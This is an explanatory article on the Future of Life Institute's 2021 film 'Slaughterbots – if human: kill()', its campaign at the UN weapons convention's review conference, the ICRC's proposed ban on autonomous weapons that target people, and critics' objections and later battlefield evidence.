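# The Slaughterbots sequel and the Future of Life Institute's campaign at the 2021 UN weapons review conference

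## Background: autonomous weapons, the UN convention and FLI before 2021

On 30 November 2021 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, released a short film called *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* and called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. The parties to a UN weapons convention held a review conference in Geneva on 13–17 December but did not agree to negotiate such a treaty. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that most of the governments that had spoken on the matter that autumn wanted new law, but any single government could block a decision at the conference.

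### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A person still decides to launch it and may also decide what kind of target it should look for, but no person chooses the specific target or the moment of the strike. Human Rights Watch prefers a definition in which sensor processing, rather than humans, determines the object of the attack.

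The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) counts an armed quadcopter that finds and kills people who fit a preset description as autonomous, but not a remotely piloted drone, because a human makes all of the drone's targeting decisions. The two machines might look identical from the ground. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind FLI's first film on the subject, told Crowder (2017) that American officials very much disliked hearing autonomous weapons called "drones", because they did not want their piloted aircraft caught up in treaty talks.

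Governments have been slow to settle on a definition of their own. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS, a working group of the convention's parties, provisionally agreed on a weapon combined with other technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". That description includes systems even if an operator set the parameters of the target beforehand. LAWS stands for "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the official UN term. According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, India, Israel and Russia insisted in 2021 on keeping the word "lethal". The majority wanted to drop it, partly because a weapon that does not kill can still violate international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and obliges fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants.

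### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and entered into force in 1983. It is a framework treaty, which means the main text holds general provisions, such as how a state joins and how the parties can add new rules, while separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. There are five protocols, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), and any party may propose another for a type of weapon that the existing ones do not cover.

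Campaigners on autonomous weapons most readily cite the convention's fourth protocol, of 1995, which prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. UNODA describes it as a ban made before anyone had used the weapon. Human Rights Watch also points out that governments adopted the ban for clarity, even though they disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding lasers. The parallel is encouraging but loose, because a blinding laser is one kind of device with one purpose, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, including some that armed forces already own and value.

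The CCW had 125 parties in January 2021, according to the political scientist Elvira Rosert. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal, as Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) points out.

*Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021) traces the consensus rule to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The convention required states to adopt later protocols in the same manner, so the 1980 procedure became a precedent. In 1995 the UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised that this procedure did not bind future meetings, because it had never been decided on, and that the parties were free to choose another, but they have kept consensus.

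Rosert granted that consensus makes reluctant states more willing to take part, and that states are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. But it also gives every party a de facto veto, and since 1980 the CCW has produced only one new ban on a category of weapon, the blinding-laser protocol. When some parties opposed bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, the governments in favor left the CCW and worked with nongovernmental organizations to negotiate treaties among themselves, in the Ottawa process (1997) and the Oslo process (2007–2008). Rosert proposed keeping consensus as the aim but letting a two-thirds majority decide when it failed. She warned that without a decision to open negotiations in 2021, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave as well.

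The parties to the convention meet annually, but 2021 mattered because it was a Review Conference year. At these conferences, held every five years, the parties examine how the treaty is working and decide on future work under it. The fifth took place in December 2016 and the sixth in December 2021.

### The talks from 2014 to 2020

France proposed autonomous weapons as a subject in 2013, and the CCW parties agreed that year to have their chair convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Such meetings ran from 2014 to 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then replaced them with a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017 and which all CCW parties may attend. Its task, as Bruun quotes it, was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". The group did not have a negotiating mandate,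 which would have instructed it to write a treaty text.

Much of the pressure for a treaty came from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations that Human Rights Watch coordinated. ICT4Peace, whose staff attended the 2017 session, thought the Campaign was the most visible and outspoken group there, at least in public. The Campaign wanted a preemptive ban on weapons that would select targets and apply force without "meaningful human control", a standard that many states have also adopted, though they still dispute what it means. The Campaign's flyer for a Geneva briefing, *The Way Forward to a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2017), gives its membership as more than 65 organizations. Its *European views on the call to ban killer robots* (2018) gives 86 in 49 countries, and an article on the 2021 conference in Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University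 blog, gives more than 180 partners. FLI is separate and much smaller. It gathered signatures and paid for films, while the Campaign sent large delegations to Geneva and lobbied governments in their capitals.

*Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), an account by the Campaign's coordinator, describes how the CCW's president postponed and then cancelled the experts' first session, planned for April 2017, because parties had not paid their dues. Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010. It settled later in 2017, and 86 countries met on 13–17 November.

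By the end of that week, 22 states had called for a ban, most recently Brazil, Iraq and Uganda. None was a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States restated their opposition, with the British and Americans arguing that it was too early. France and Germany proposed a compromise, a political declaration and a code of conduct with no legal force. The group agreed only to meet for ten more days in 2018. Wareham, who had hoped for at least four weeks of meetings and a finished protocol by the end of 2019, reports that the Campaign called 2017 a "lost year". Because the group needed consensus, a few more supporters would not have been enough, and the opponents included several of the states best placed to build the weapons.

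The group's main product was a set of 11 guiding principles, which it adopted in 2018 and 2019. They affirm, in Bruun's summary, that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, that humans and not machines remain responsible for their use, and that compliance with the law requires human–machine interaction of various types and degrees. Every party could accept this because the principles do not specify which types or degrees. In 2019 the parties also widened the group's mandate, asking it to consider, clarify and possibly develop "aspects of the normative and operational framework", meaning the rules and practices that bear on autonomous weapons. Governments that wanted a treaty could read "develop" as an opening, though "possibly" left their opponents free to refuse one. The Covid-19 pandemic then disrupted the meetings for more than a year, and the mandate was due to expire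 in 2021.

### FLI's open letter and pledge

FLI was founded in 2014 and entered the debate the following year. On 28 July 2015, at an artificial intelligence conference in Buenos Aires, Russell and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh announced an open letter on autonomous weapons. FLI "helped organize" the letter, according to its co-founder Tegmark (2015) in *Open letter on AI weapons*.

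The case in the Future of Life Institute's letter concerns proliferation. The signatories argued that if any major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race is virtually inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, they wrote, autonomous weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them cheaply, and they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They will then reach the black market, and after that terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. The signatories acknowledged the argument that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the side that owns them, but worried that it would also make going to war easier. They were also open about their professional interest, fearing that a public backlash against killing machines could deprive their field of the chance to do good. Very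 little of this addresses whether and how such weapons can comply with humanitarian law, the question that occupied the diplomats in Geneva.

The letter ends by requesting "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It does not single out weapons that target people, and it does not define "offensive" or "meaningful".

Press accounts often gave the number of signatures as 20,000, which can mislead because about one in seven signatories were researchers in artificial intelligence or robotics (2,981 of 20,171 in one tally by the Future of Life Institute, 2015). That is still many specialists to object publicly to a military use of their own work.

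The second initiative was the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, which Max Tegmark announced in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. Its signatories promise that they themselves will "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons, and they call on governments to pass laws against them. At the launch, the Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 organizations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries as signatories. They included Google DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The number of organizations later passed 250, and the list includes the Sisters of St. Francis and a firm of architects as well as laboratories and robot makers. The pledge has no provision for checking compliance.

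### *Slaughterbots* (2017)

A short film released between the letter and the pledge made FLI's campaign widely known. Russell told Crowder that the idea grew out of frustration. A very senior US defense official had assured him, in all seriousness, that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer in the *Terminator* films. That had never been the worry, and Russell concluded that a short film might explain the real one better than more meetings. He wrote a one-page treatment, a production company turned it into a script that kept little of his original, and FLI paid for the film.

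The film runs for just under eight minutes. It opens in the style of a Silicon Valley product launch, with a chief executive on stage showing off a drone that fits in his hand. The drone carries a camera, face recognition and a small shaped explosive. It dives at a mannequin and blows open the skull, and the audience applauds. A screen behind the executive then shows the drones killing a group of men, and he says, as Vice quotes him, "Now trust me, these are all bad guys." Later, attackers nobody can identify use the same product to murder members of Congress and student activists.

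Russell then appears as himself and warns that the technology in the film already exists and only needs to be combined and made smaller, a claim that some defense analysts disputed. He says that artificial intelligence could do humanity enormous good, even in defense, but that letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom. He adds that thousands of fellow researchers agree and that "the window to act is closing fast," a line quoted by Common Dreams (2017).

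Scale worried him more than precision. He told Crowder that someone who wants a few dozen armed drones may as well hire pilots, since humans were still better at flying them. Autonomy becomes necessary only for launching tens of thousands at once, he said, and at that point the number of deaths no longer depends on how many people are willing to take part. He compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software contains a loop and can handle more work if the company buys more hardware. On this view, a small, cheap anti-personnel weapon becomes a weapon of mass destruction because its owner can have as many as he likes.

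Russell showed the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, the opening day of the experts' first session, at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Cussins (2017) announced it on FLI's website the next day in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*. Wareham credits the film with a central part in that fortnight's press coverage. The Campaign had an interest in that view, but ICT4Peace agreed that the film had "set the tone for the public debate". ICT4Peace also noted that delegations at the session were still debating the basics.

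Estimates of the audience vary widely. Crowder, writing in early December 2017, mentioned hundreds of thousands of hits on YouTube, and the count there later passed two million. The Future of Life Institute's press release for the second film, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), claimed more than 70 million views. Part of the gap is due to time, since Crowder wrote three weeks after the first film's release and FLI four years after. Most of the rest probably comes from copies on other sites and social networks, but FLI gave no breakdown, and its figure is best treated as a claim by the organization that paid for the film.

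Russell told Crowder that he put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even, and thought that weaker measures, such as an informal moratorium, might come first and buy some time. He also suggested that a treaty might prohibit only antipersonnel weapons and still allow autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat, where the danger of mass killing was smaller. That was a narrower ban than the one in FLI's 2015 letter, and much closer to what FLI would ask for in 2021.

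## The 2021 film: what it shows and what it argues

FLI released *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* thirteen days before the Review Conference opened. Space Film & VFX produced it. The title imitates a line of computer code that runs the command "kill" if the sensors detect a human.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist, led FLI's work on autonomous weapons and did much of the talking. She, Tegmark and Russell discussed the ideas behind the film in a long interview released on 2 December, according to FLI's campaign web page, *If Human*. A panel discussion had come out the day before. Will Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, announced Tegmark and Russell as its technical experts, with Richard Moyes to speak for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Maya Brehm for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral body with a leading role in developing the law of armed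 conflict. Brehm was to explain the film's policy, which FLI had taken from the ICRC. FLI also asked its readers to sign an Amnesty International petition.

The BBC gave the campaign a second platform. Russell gave that year's Reith Lectures, one of Britain's most prominent public lecture series, and the BBC broadcast his talk on AI in warfare on 8 December. Javorsky promoted the film on several BBC programs around the same time, and one of them, *Click*, showed parts of both films. In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Scott objected that the BBC had presented a campaigner as a neutral expert. He timed the recording and found that Russell spoke for 74% of it, but a lecturer would be expected to do most of the talking. His better complaint is that the BBC had promised a talk on AI in warfare and broadcast one almost entirely about autonomous weapons, though Scott expects Western armies to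 use AI mostly for supply and for sorting information.

The film had passed two million views on YouTube by 8 December, according to *Popular Mechanics*. *FLI December 2021 Newsletter* (Will Jones, 2021) put the audience at more than 10 million people across YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. The newsletter is dated 21 December but describes the conference as "next week", so the figure is probably older than that date. It is FLI's own figure, given without a breakdown, and presumably counts views rather than people.

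### The scenes

The 2017 film followed one product from the sales pitch to the murders, but the sequel has no single product or villain. Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* describes a series of invented news clips in which drones and gun-carrying robots recognize faces and kill protesters and police, help bank robbers, and assassinate scientists. TNW's *‘Slaughterbots’ are a step away from your neighborhood* (2021) also describes mass executions at polling stations and attacks on particular demographic groups, and none of the scenes in either article takes place in a war.

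The gun-carrying robots had a recent model, a robot dog with a sniper rifle on its back that Ghost Robotics exhibited in October 2021. The company later denied that the machine was fully autonomous.

The film ends by presenting a ban by states as the solution to the weapons. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called this "a concrete path to avert the dystopian outcome". Including it is the main difference in purpose between the two films. Russell ended the first with a general appeal to act before it was too late. By late 2021, FLI had a specific rule to recommend and a meeting where governments could, in principle, take it up.

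### From cheap drones to a treaty

The argument starts with how the weapon works. FLI published Taylor Jones's *An introduction to the issue of Autonomous Weapons* (2021) on the day of the film's release. Jones explains that the weapon carries a "target profile", a generalized description of what it should attack. Its software compares the profile with sensor data, such as images of faces, and the weapon fires when the two match. Because software now does the operator's work, the weapon can improve as software does, becoming faster, cheaper and available in larger numbers.

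In an essay on his years of campaigning, Russell (2022) imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them. Russell calls the scenario speculative, but part of it has been tested. In 2018, a Swiss government drone center set off a three-gram shaped charge against a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

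The bank robbers in the film illustrate how small, cheap weapons spread. Tegmark told Axios that the weapons in the film "are mainly going to be used by civilians on civilians". He gave TNW the example of a drug cartel that can buy one for the price of an AK-47. In his example, the cartel would prefer the drone because nobody gets caught and because it can get past a judge's bodyguards by flying through the bedroom window.

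The weapons in the film do harm by working as intended. Russell has come to think that campaigners made "a strategic mistake" when they concentrated on accidents, such as a robot shooting children who are playing with toy guns. Better accuracy makes a weapon more dangerous if the fear is that it will kill exactly the people its owner wants dead. FLI's December newsletter, however, also cited a US Air Force targeting algorithm that was right about 25% of the time despite a confidence level of 90%. That is a good reason to distrust such systems, but it supports a different argument, that they are unreliable.

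Tegmark then argued that the countries with the strongest armed forces would be "the biggest losers". Their advantage lies in equipment that others cannot afford, and a weapon of mass destruction that costs as much as a smartphone would erase much of that advantage. Russell had made the same appeal to self-interest to diplomats in Geneva as early as 2015. He found himself "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but less popular with the Americans and the British, whom he most needed to convince.

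His precedent is biological weapons. American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson in 1966 that these weapons would become a cheap way to kill on a mass scale. Nixon came to agree that they would reduce American security and gave them up in 1969, and Britain helped start the talks that led to a treaty. The parallel holds for cost but is weaker on usefulness, because germs are slow and hard to aim, so an army gives up little by renouncing them, whereas small drones have become a standard weapon in Ukraine.

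Javorsky drew a different lesson from the same ban. She said people now think of biology as a source of cures partly because the treaty kept it from becoming a source of weapons, and that AI needed the same protection. The 2015 open letter had raised a similar concern about the field's reputation. This argument suits researchers and technology companies but would probably not persuade a defense ministry.

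On 13 December 2021, the day the conference opened, Tegmark told TNW that he did not expect a global ban that week. He thought individual countries might gradually sign up to new rules, until the weapons carried such a stigma that every military power came under pressure to agree. The plan he described could therefore continue even if the conference failed.

Russell's emphasis on stigma also explains his doubts about a compromise. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house in Boston, where they discussed outlawing only weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. Their model was the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Such a rule would prevent swarms of tiny lethal weapons while letting the major powers keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought it better than nothing,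 but it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pushing at the limit. He believes the bans on chemical and biological weapons have held up well in part because they are morally simple.

Stigma will not deter drug cartels, so the treaty has to keep these weapons from criminals by limiting supply. Criminals can buy an autonomous weapon for the price of a rifle only if somebody mass-produces it, and governments can forbid their own manufacturers to do that.

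Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, doubted that states would go along. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argued that weapons treaties are effective only where states share a political interest and expect the weapon to do them more harm than good. He thought this was especially hard to establish while nobody knew what the technology could do, and he expected that rules motivated by fear would not last. Tegmark and Russell accept the same test, since they also appeal to national interest, but they disagree with Nasu about whether the major powers can be persuaded that the weapons are a net loss.

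### Scharre's objections

The best-known critic of the first film was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), the opening of an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, he granted that the film "works great" as propaganda but dismissed it as an argument for a ban. His objections matter for the sequel too, because FLI kept the basic scenario.

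Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes Scharre's list of four assumptions behind the story: governments mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, no defense against them works, governments cannot keep them from terrorists, and terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre found these "questionable, at best". He pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He recommended more than one layer of defense against the film's bigger drones, which blast holes in walls to let the small ones through.

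He also thought a ban would be ineffective. Terrorists can already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, much as they use cars to ram crowds, and no treaty will take the parts off the market. He was also unsure whether a ban would cover the weapons in the film, since they pick out their victims quite precisely.

Russell, Tegmark and their colleagues Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They argued that autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction and that Scharre's pessimism about bans was inconsistent with the historical record. They called the hope that an unregulated arms race would make people safer "at best, wishful thinking".

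The disagreement had narrowed by the end of the exchange. Scharre wrote in his last reply that both sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and about how institutions react to new technology (CNAS (2018) carries the reply's opening). In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) mentioned a recent attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones. He predicted more such attacks, with more drones and greater autonomy, and eventually swarms. He did not think non-state groups were likely to reach a scale that deserved to be called mass destruction.

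That last judgment supports the campaign, perhaps more than Scharre intended. If terrorists cannot build huge swarms themselves, the massacres depend on some state mass-producing the drones first, and a treaty can restrain states. His point about hobby drones is harder to answer for the smaller crimes, because killing one scientist or judge takes a single drone, which a competent amateur may be able to make. So a ban would probably do least to prevent the attacks in the sequel that look most like ordinary crime.

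His doubt about coverage is less convincing now, because in 2021 FLI asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however precisely they do it.

Another critic, in a forum discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, pointed out that three years after the first film nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, which suggested that they were not that easy to build or that useful. This is fair about palm-sized drones with face recognition, but larger drones were on sale. Russell recalls the Russian ambassador asking him angrily in 2017, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" Earlier that year, the Turkish state-owned company STM had unveiled the Kargu. The current version, the Kargu-2, is the size of a dinner plate and carries about three pounds of explosives.

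### The claim about Libya

FLI answered the charge of science fiction by claiming in the press release that slaughterbots "have been used on the battlefield" since 2017. In the accompanying explainer, it cited as evidence a UN report that had "documented" an autonomous weapon hunting down retreating forces.

This was the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), the cover letter to the UN panel's 548-page report for the Security Council. In March 2020, Libyan government forces with Turkish support drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack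 targets without requiring data connectivity". Rešlová reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The panel's "or" leaves unclear which machine attacked whom. Its remark about programming describes what the drones could do without a radio link, but the panel did not say the link was off during any particular strike. It also did not attribute a death to the Kargu-2, as WRVO's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) noted at the time. The next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but the phrase most naturally refers to anti-aircraft missile systems. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer, told *The Verge* that rockets and howitzers had fired in the same battle, which makes it even harder to assign casualties to one weapon.

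It is also unclear how the panel could have known. According to Theatrum Belli, a French defense site, the panel gathered most of its evidence from a distance because of the fighting and the pandemic, and relied largely on witnesses and social media. Without intercepting a drone's radio signals, an observer can hardly tell whether somebody is flying it. STM denied the story, and its chief executive insisted that an operator has to press a button, the EurAsian Times reported. The denial deserves some suspicion because STM had advertised that the drone could use machine learning against vehicles and people.

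The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who had helped bring the passage to public attention, thought the panel "heavily implies" autonomous attacks. But in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he conceded that although the drone was able to attack people by itself, nobody knew whether an operator had let it. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, called it "impossible to say" whether the drones' behavior counted as autonomous. They might only have locked on to moving objects and followed them, as older missiles do.

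FLI therefore overstated its evidence. It could have said that a weapon capable of attacking people autonomously had reached a battlefield, and that someone might have used it that way. Russell repeated the stronger claim in 2022, when he wrote that Haftar's men were "autonomously" hunted down, adding the adverb before the panel's own words. The more careful claim would still have served the campaign, because the drones had reached Libya despite a UN arms embargo. The UNIDIR commentary also concluded that the first users of such weapons would be forces willing to accept unreliable ones, rather than rich and cautious states.

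### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Better evidence has since come from the war in Ukraine. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, summarizes Ukrainian drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi's account to *New Scientist*. He said that about two years earlier, near Bakhmut, his side sent out drones that lost contact with their operators on entering a set area. The drones then searched for targets, assessed them and attacked without human intervention. Afterwards the Ukrainians found wrecked vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. If this is right, autonomous weapons have killed people whom no human had selected as targets. But the account comes from a developer describing his own side's test, and the link between the drones and the deaths is inferred from what was found afterwards. Ukraine has not adopted the method widely.

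On 6 July 2026, a small Russian winged drone heading for a gas station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded from this and other wrecks that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that they recovered an Nvidia computing module and could read its object-recognition software because it was unencrypted. This physical evidence is much stronger than what the Libyan report offered. But the drone was looking for a gas station, not the people it killed, so a ban limited to anti-personnel autonomous weapons might not have covered it.

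Scharre's countermeasures have had mixed results in war. *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо*, an explanatory article published by LB.ua in October 2026, describes the growing use of AI-guided drones and why electronic jamming may stop working against them. A drone that steers itself to the target has no radio link for the enemy to cut. Physical barriers have held up better, so chicken wire was a reasonable suggestion, at least where there is time to put it up. Tu.no illustrates its story with a human-controlled Russian drone caught in a net over a road in the Donetsk region.

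The weapons are also spreading, though so far mainly through armies and ordinary arms deals. STM completed a second export sale of the Kargu in June 2025, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025). McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely. The pressure toward autonomy has come from the Russian and Ukrainian armies trying to get their drones past each other's jammers, whereas Tegmark had expected civilians to do most of the killing.

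## The proposed rule: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people

The rule that FLI's film recommends comes from the ICRC (2021), which published a position on 12 May 2021 asking governments to adopt new, legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. The ban on weapons that target people was one part of that proposal.

### The ICRC's recommendations

The ICRC wants governments to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Commanders who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot direct it at a military target or limit the harm to civilians, and humanitarian law requires them to do both. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons", even if they are predictable.

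Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, within limits. The ICRC suggests restricting their targets to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, radars and warships, which are military however they are being used. A hotel is a military objective only while troops are using it. The rules would also limit how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many strikes it makes, and would keep it away from civilians. A human would have to supervise it and be able to intervene or switch it off in time. The ICRC says armed forces already observe most of these limits most of the time, and it wants to make them law before armed forces relax them.

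The ICRC's call for law was new. Since 2015 it had urged governments to agree on limits, but it had left open whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices. Its president, Peter Maurer, explained the change in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, the speech presenting the new position. He said new law would clarify how existing rules constrain these weapons and would add to those rules, partly to deal with ethical concerns. The ICRC's support carried unusual weight because it traditionally helps prepare new humanitarian law and because it works with armed forces as well as campaigners.

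The proposal's combination of bans and regulations also helped the talks. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a comment by the British disarmament group Article 36, welcomed it as a way to end years of people talking past each other. The French defense ministry's ethics committee had recently arrived at a similar division between unacceptable systems and those that need regulation. By September, Moyes (2021) reported in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* that even France and Germany, which did not want a treaty at that stage, were arguing within this structure, though Britain, India, Russia and the United States were not.

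The ICRC thought political declarations and codes of practice would not be enough on their own. In *Autonomous weapons*, its statement for the March 2022 experts' meeting, it doubted that such commitments would be precise enough to stop one state from developing weapons that another considers illegal. It also answered the objection that nobody had yet shown enough humanitarian harm to justify new rules. It pointed out that landmines, like autonomous weapons, are triggered by their victims, and that their effects on civilians are well documented.

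### What FLI took from the position

In its press release for the film, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the ban on weapons that target people "a central tenet" of the ICRC's position and endorsed the call for a new treaty. The release did not mention the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons or its proposed limits on other autonomous weapons. FLI's campaign website includes both, but FLI's *Slaughterbots are here* lists "No human targets" first and unpredictability second, reversing the ICRC's order.

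The focus on weapons that target people reflected a choice about publicity more than a narrower policy. On its policy page, the Future of Life Institute asks for bans on autonomous weapons that target humans, are highly unpredictable, or function beyond meaningful human control, and for regulation of all other autonomous weapons. A rule against machines that kill people is much easier to convey in a short film than a limit on the geographical scope of an attack.

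Emphasizing a ban on targeting people has a drawback, because such a ban might not have covered the Russian drone that was heading for a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. The ICRC's limits on other weapons would have covered it, both because a gas station is not a military objective by nature and because the drone was flying where civilians were present.

FLI and the ICRC also want the ban for different reasons. FLI worries mainly about cheap mass killing, much of it in peacetime, while the ICRC's legal argument concerns armed conflict. Humanitarian law does not cover peacetime crimes such as bank robberies. The word "designed" in the ICRC's text is therefore the important one for FLI's purposes, because a ban on weapons designed to attack people can apply to the manufacturer before anyone has used one.

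### Why people and not objects

The ICRC's ethical objection is to how the decision to kill is made. A human who decides to kill can take responsibility for it, can recognize the victim as a person, and can hold back even when the law permits the shot. An autonomous weapon replaces that decision with a match between sensor data and a target profile, which the ICRC calls "death by algorithm". The objection would still apply if better sensors allowed the weapon to hit only lawful targets.

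The ICRC admits that people who share this unease often don't make clear whether they object to all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. It proposes a ban only for weapons that target people, where it considers the concern most acute.

Its legal argument is about whether a weapon can recognize people who are protected from attack. Soldiers may attack civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. They may not attack combatants who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. People surrender and react to wounds in so many ways that the ICRC doubts anyone could put them all into a target profile. A person's status can also change after launch, so a commander's correct judgment may be wrong by the time the weapon fires.

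The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives examples of how hard it can be to judge whether someone is a lawful target. To a sensor that registers only movements, a soldier who is putting down his rifle and raising his hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder it and shoot. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is a lawful target if he is helping the enemy, but not if he plans to sell them for his own profit.

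Surrender is the more important part of this argument because it applies even on a battlefield with no civilians. An artillery shell cannot recognize surrender either, but the person who fires it chooses where and when it lands.

The precedent is the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines, which prohibits mines that a person sets off but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC regards mines as crude autonomous weapons, so in its view most governments have already accepted this distinction.

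The ICRC also argued that the ban would fit existing practice. In May 2021 it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use other than landmines. Some border posts had sentry guns that selected human targets by themselves, but an operator still had to authorize the shot. Six months later FLI announced that slaughterbots had already been used on the battlefield. The ICRC has not made the same claim. In its 2025 paper, it cites the UN report on Libya only as evidence of a trend toward more kinds of target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, as reissued in December 2025, still describes these weapons as currently used "against objects rather than persons".

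### Four weapons under the proposed rules

The ICRC names hand-held armed quadcopters with facial recognition among the machines that could become autonomous weapons. A quadcopter is not yet an autonomous weapon if an operator approves every strike, but a software update or a change of doctrine would be enough to make it one. The anti-personnel ban would then apply.

The rule is hard to apply to a drone loaded with one person's photograph. The ICRC's test for autonomy is whether a person chooses the specific target. Somebody who sends a drone after a named scientist has arguably chosen the target, even without knowing where or when the drone will find her. The ICRC probably means to cover this drone, but its background paper does not discuss the problem. A treaty would have to address it, because otherwise the assassinations in FLI's film might fall outside the ban.

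**A ship's missile-defense gun** would remain legal under the proposed limits. Navies already use such guns, and the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons because nobody on board picks out the individual missile. But an incoming missile is a military objective by nature and carries no crew, and the operator can normally override the gun. FLI's website gives missile defense as an example of military AI that does not raise "such concerns", which is roughly right about the outcome, although the ICRC would still regulate the gun. Using the same gun against a small boat that might belong to fishermen would be harder to justify, but the ICRC does not address that case.

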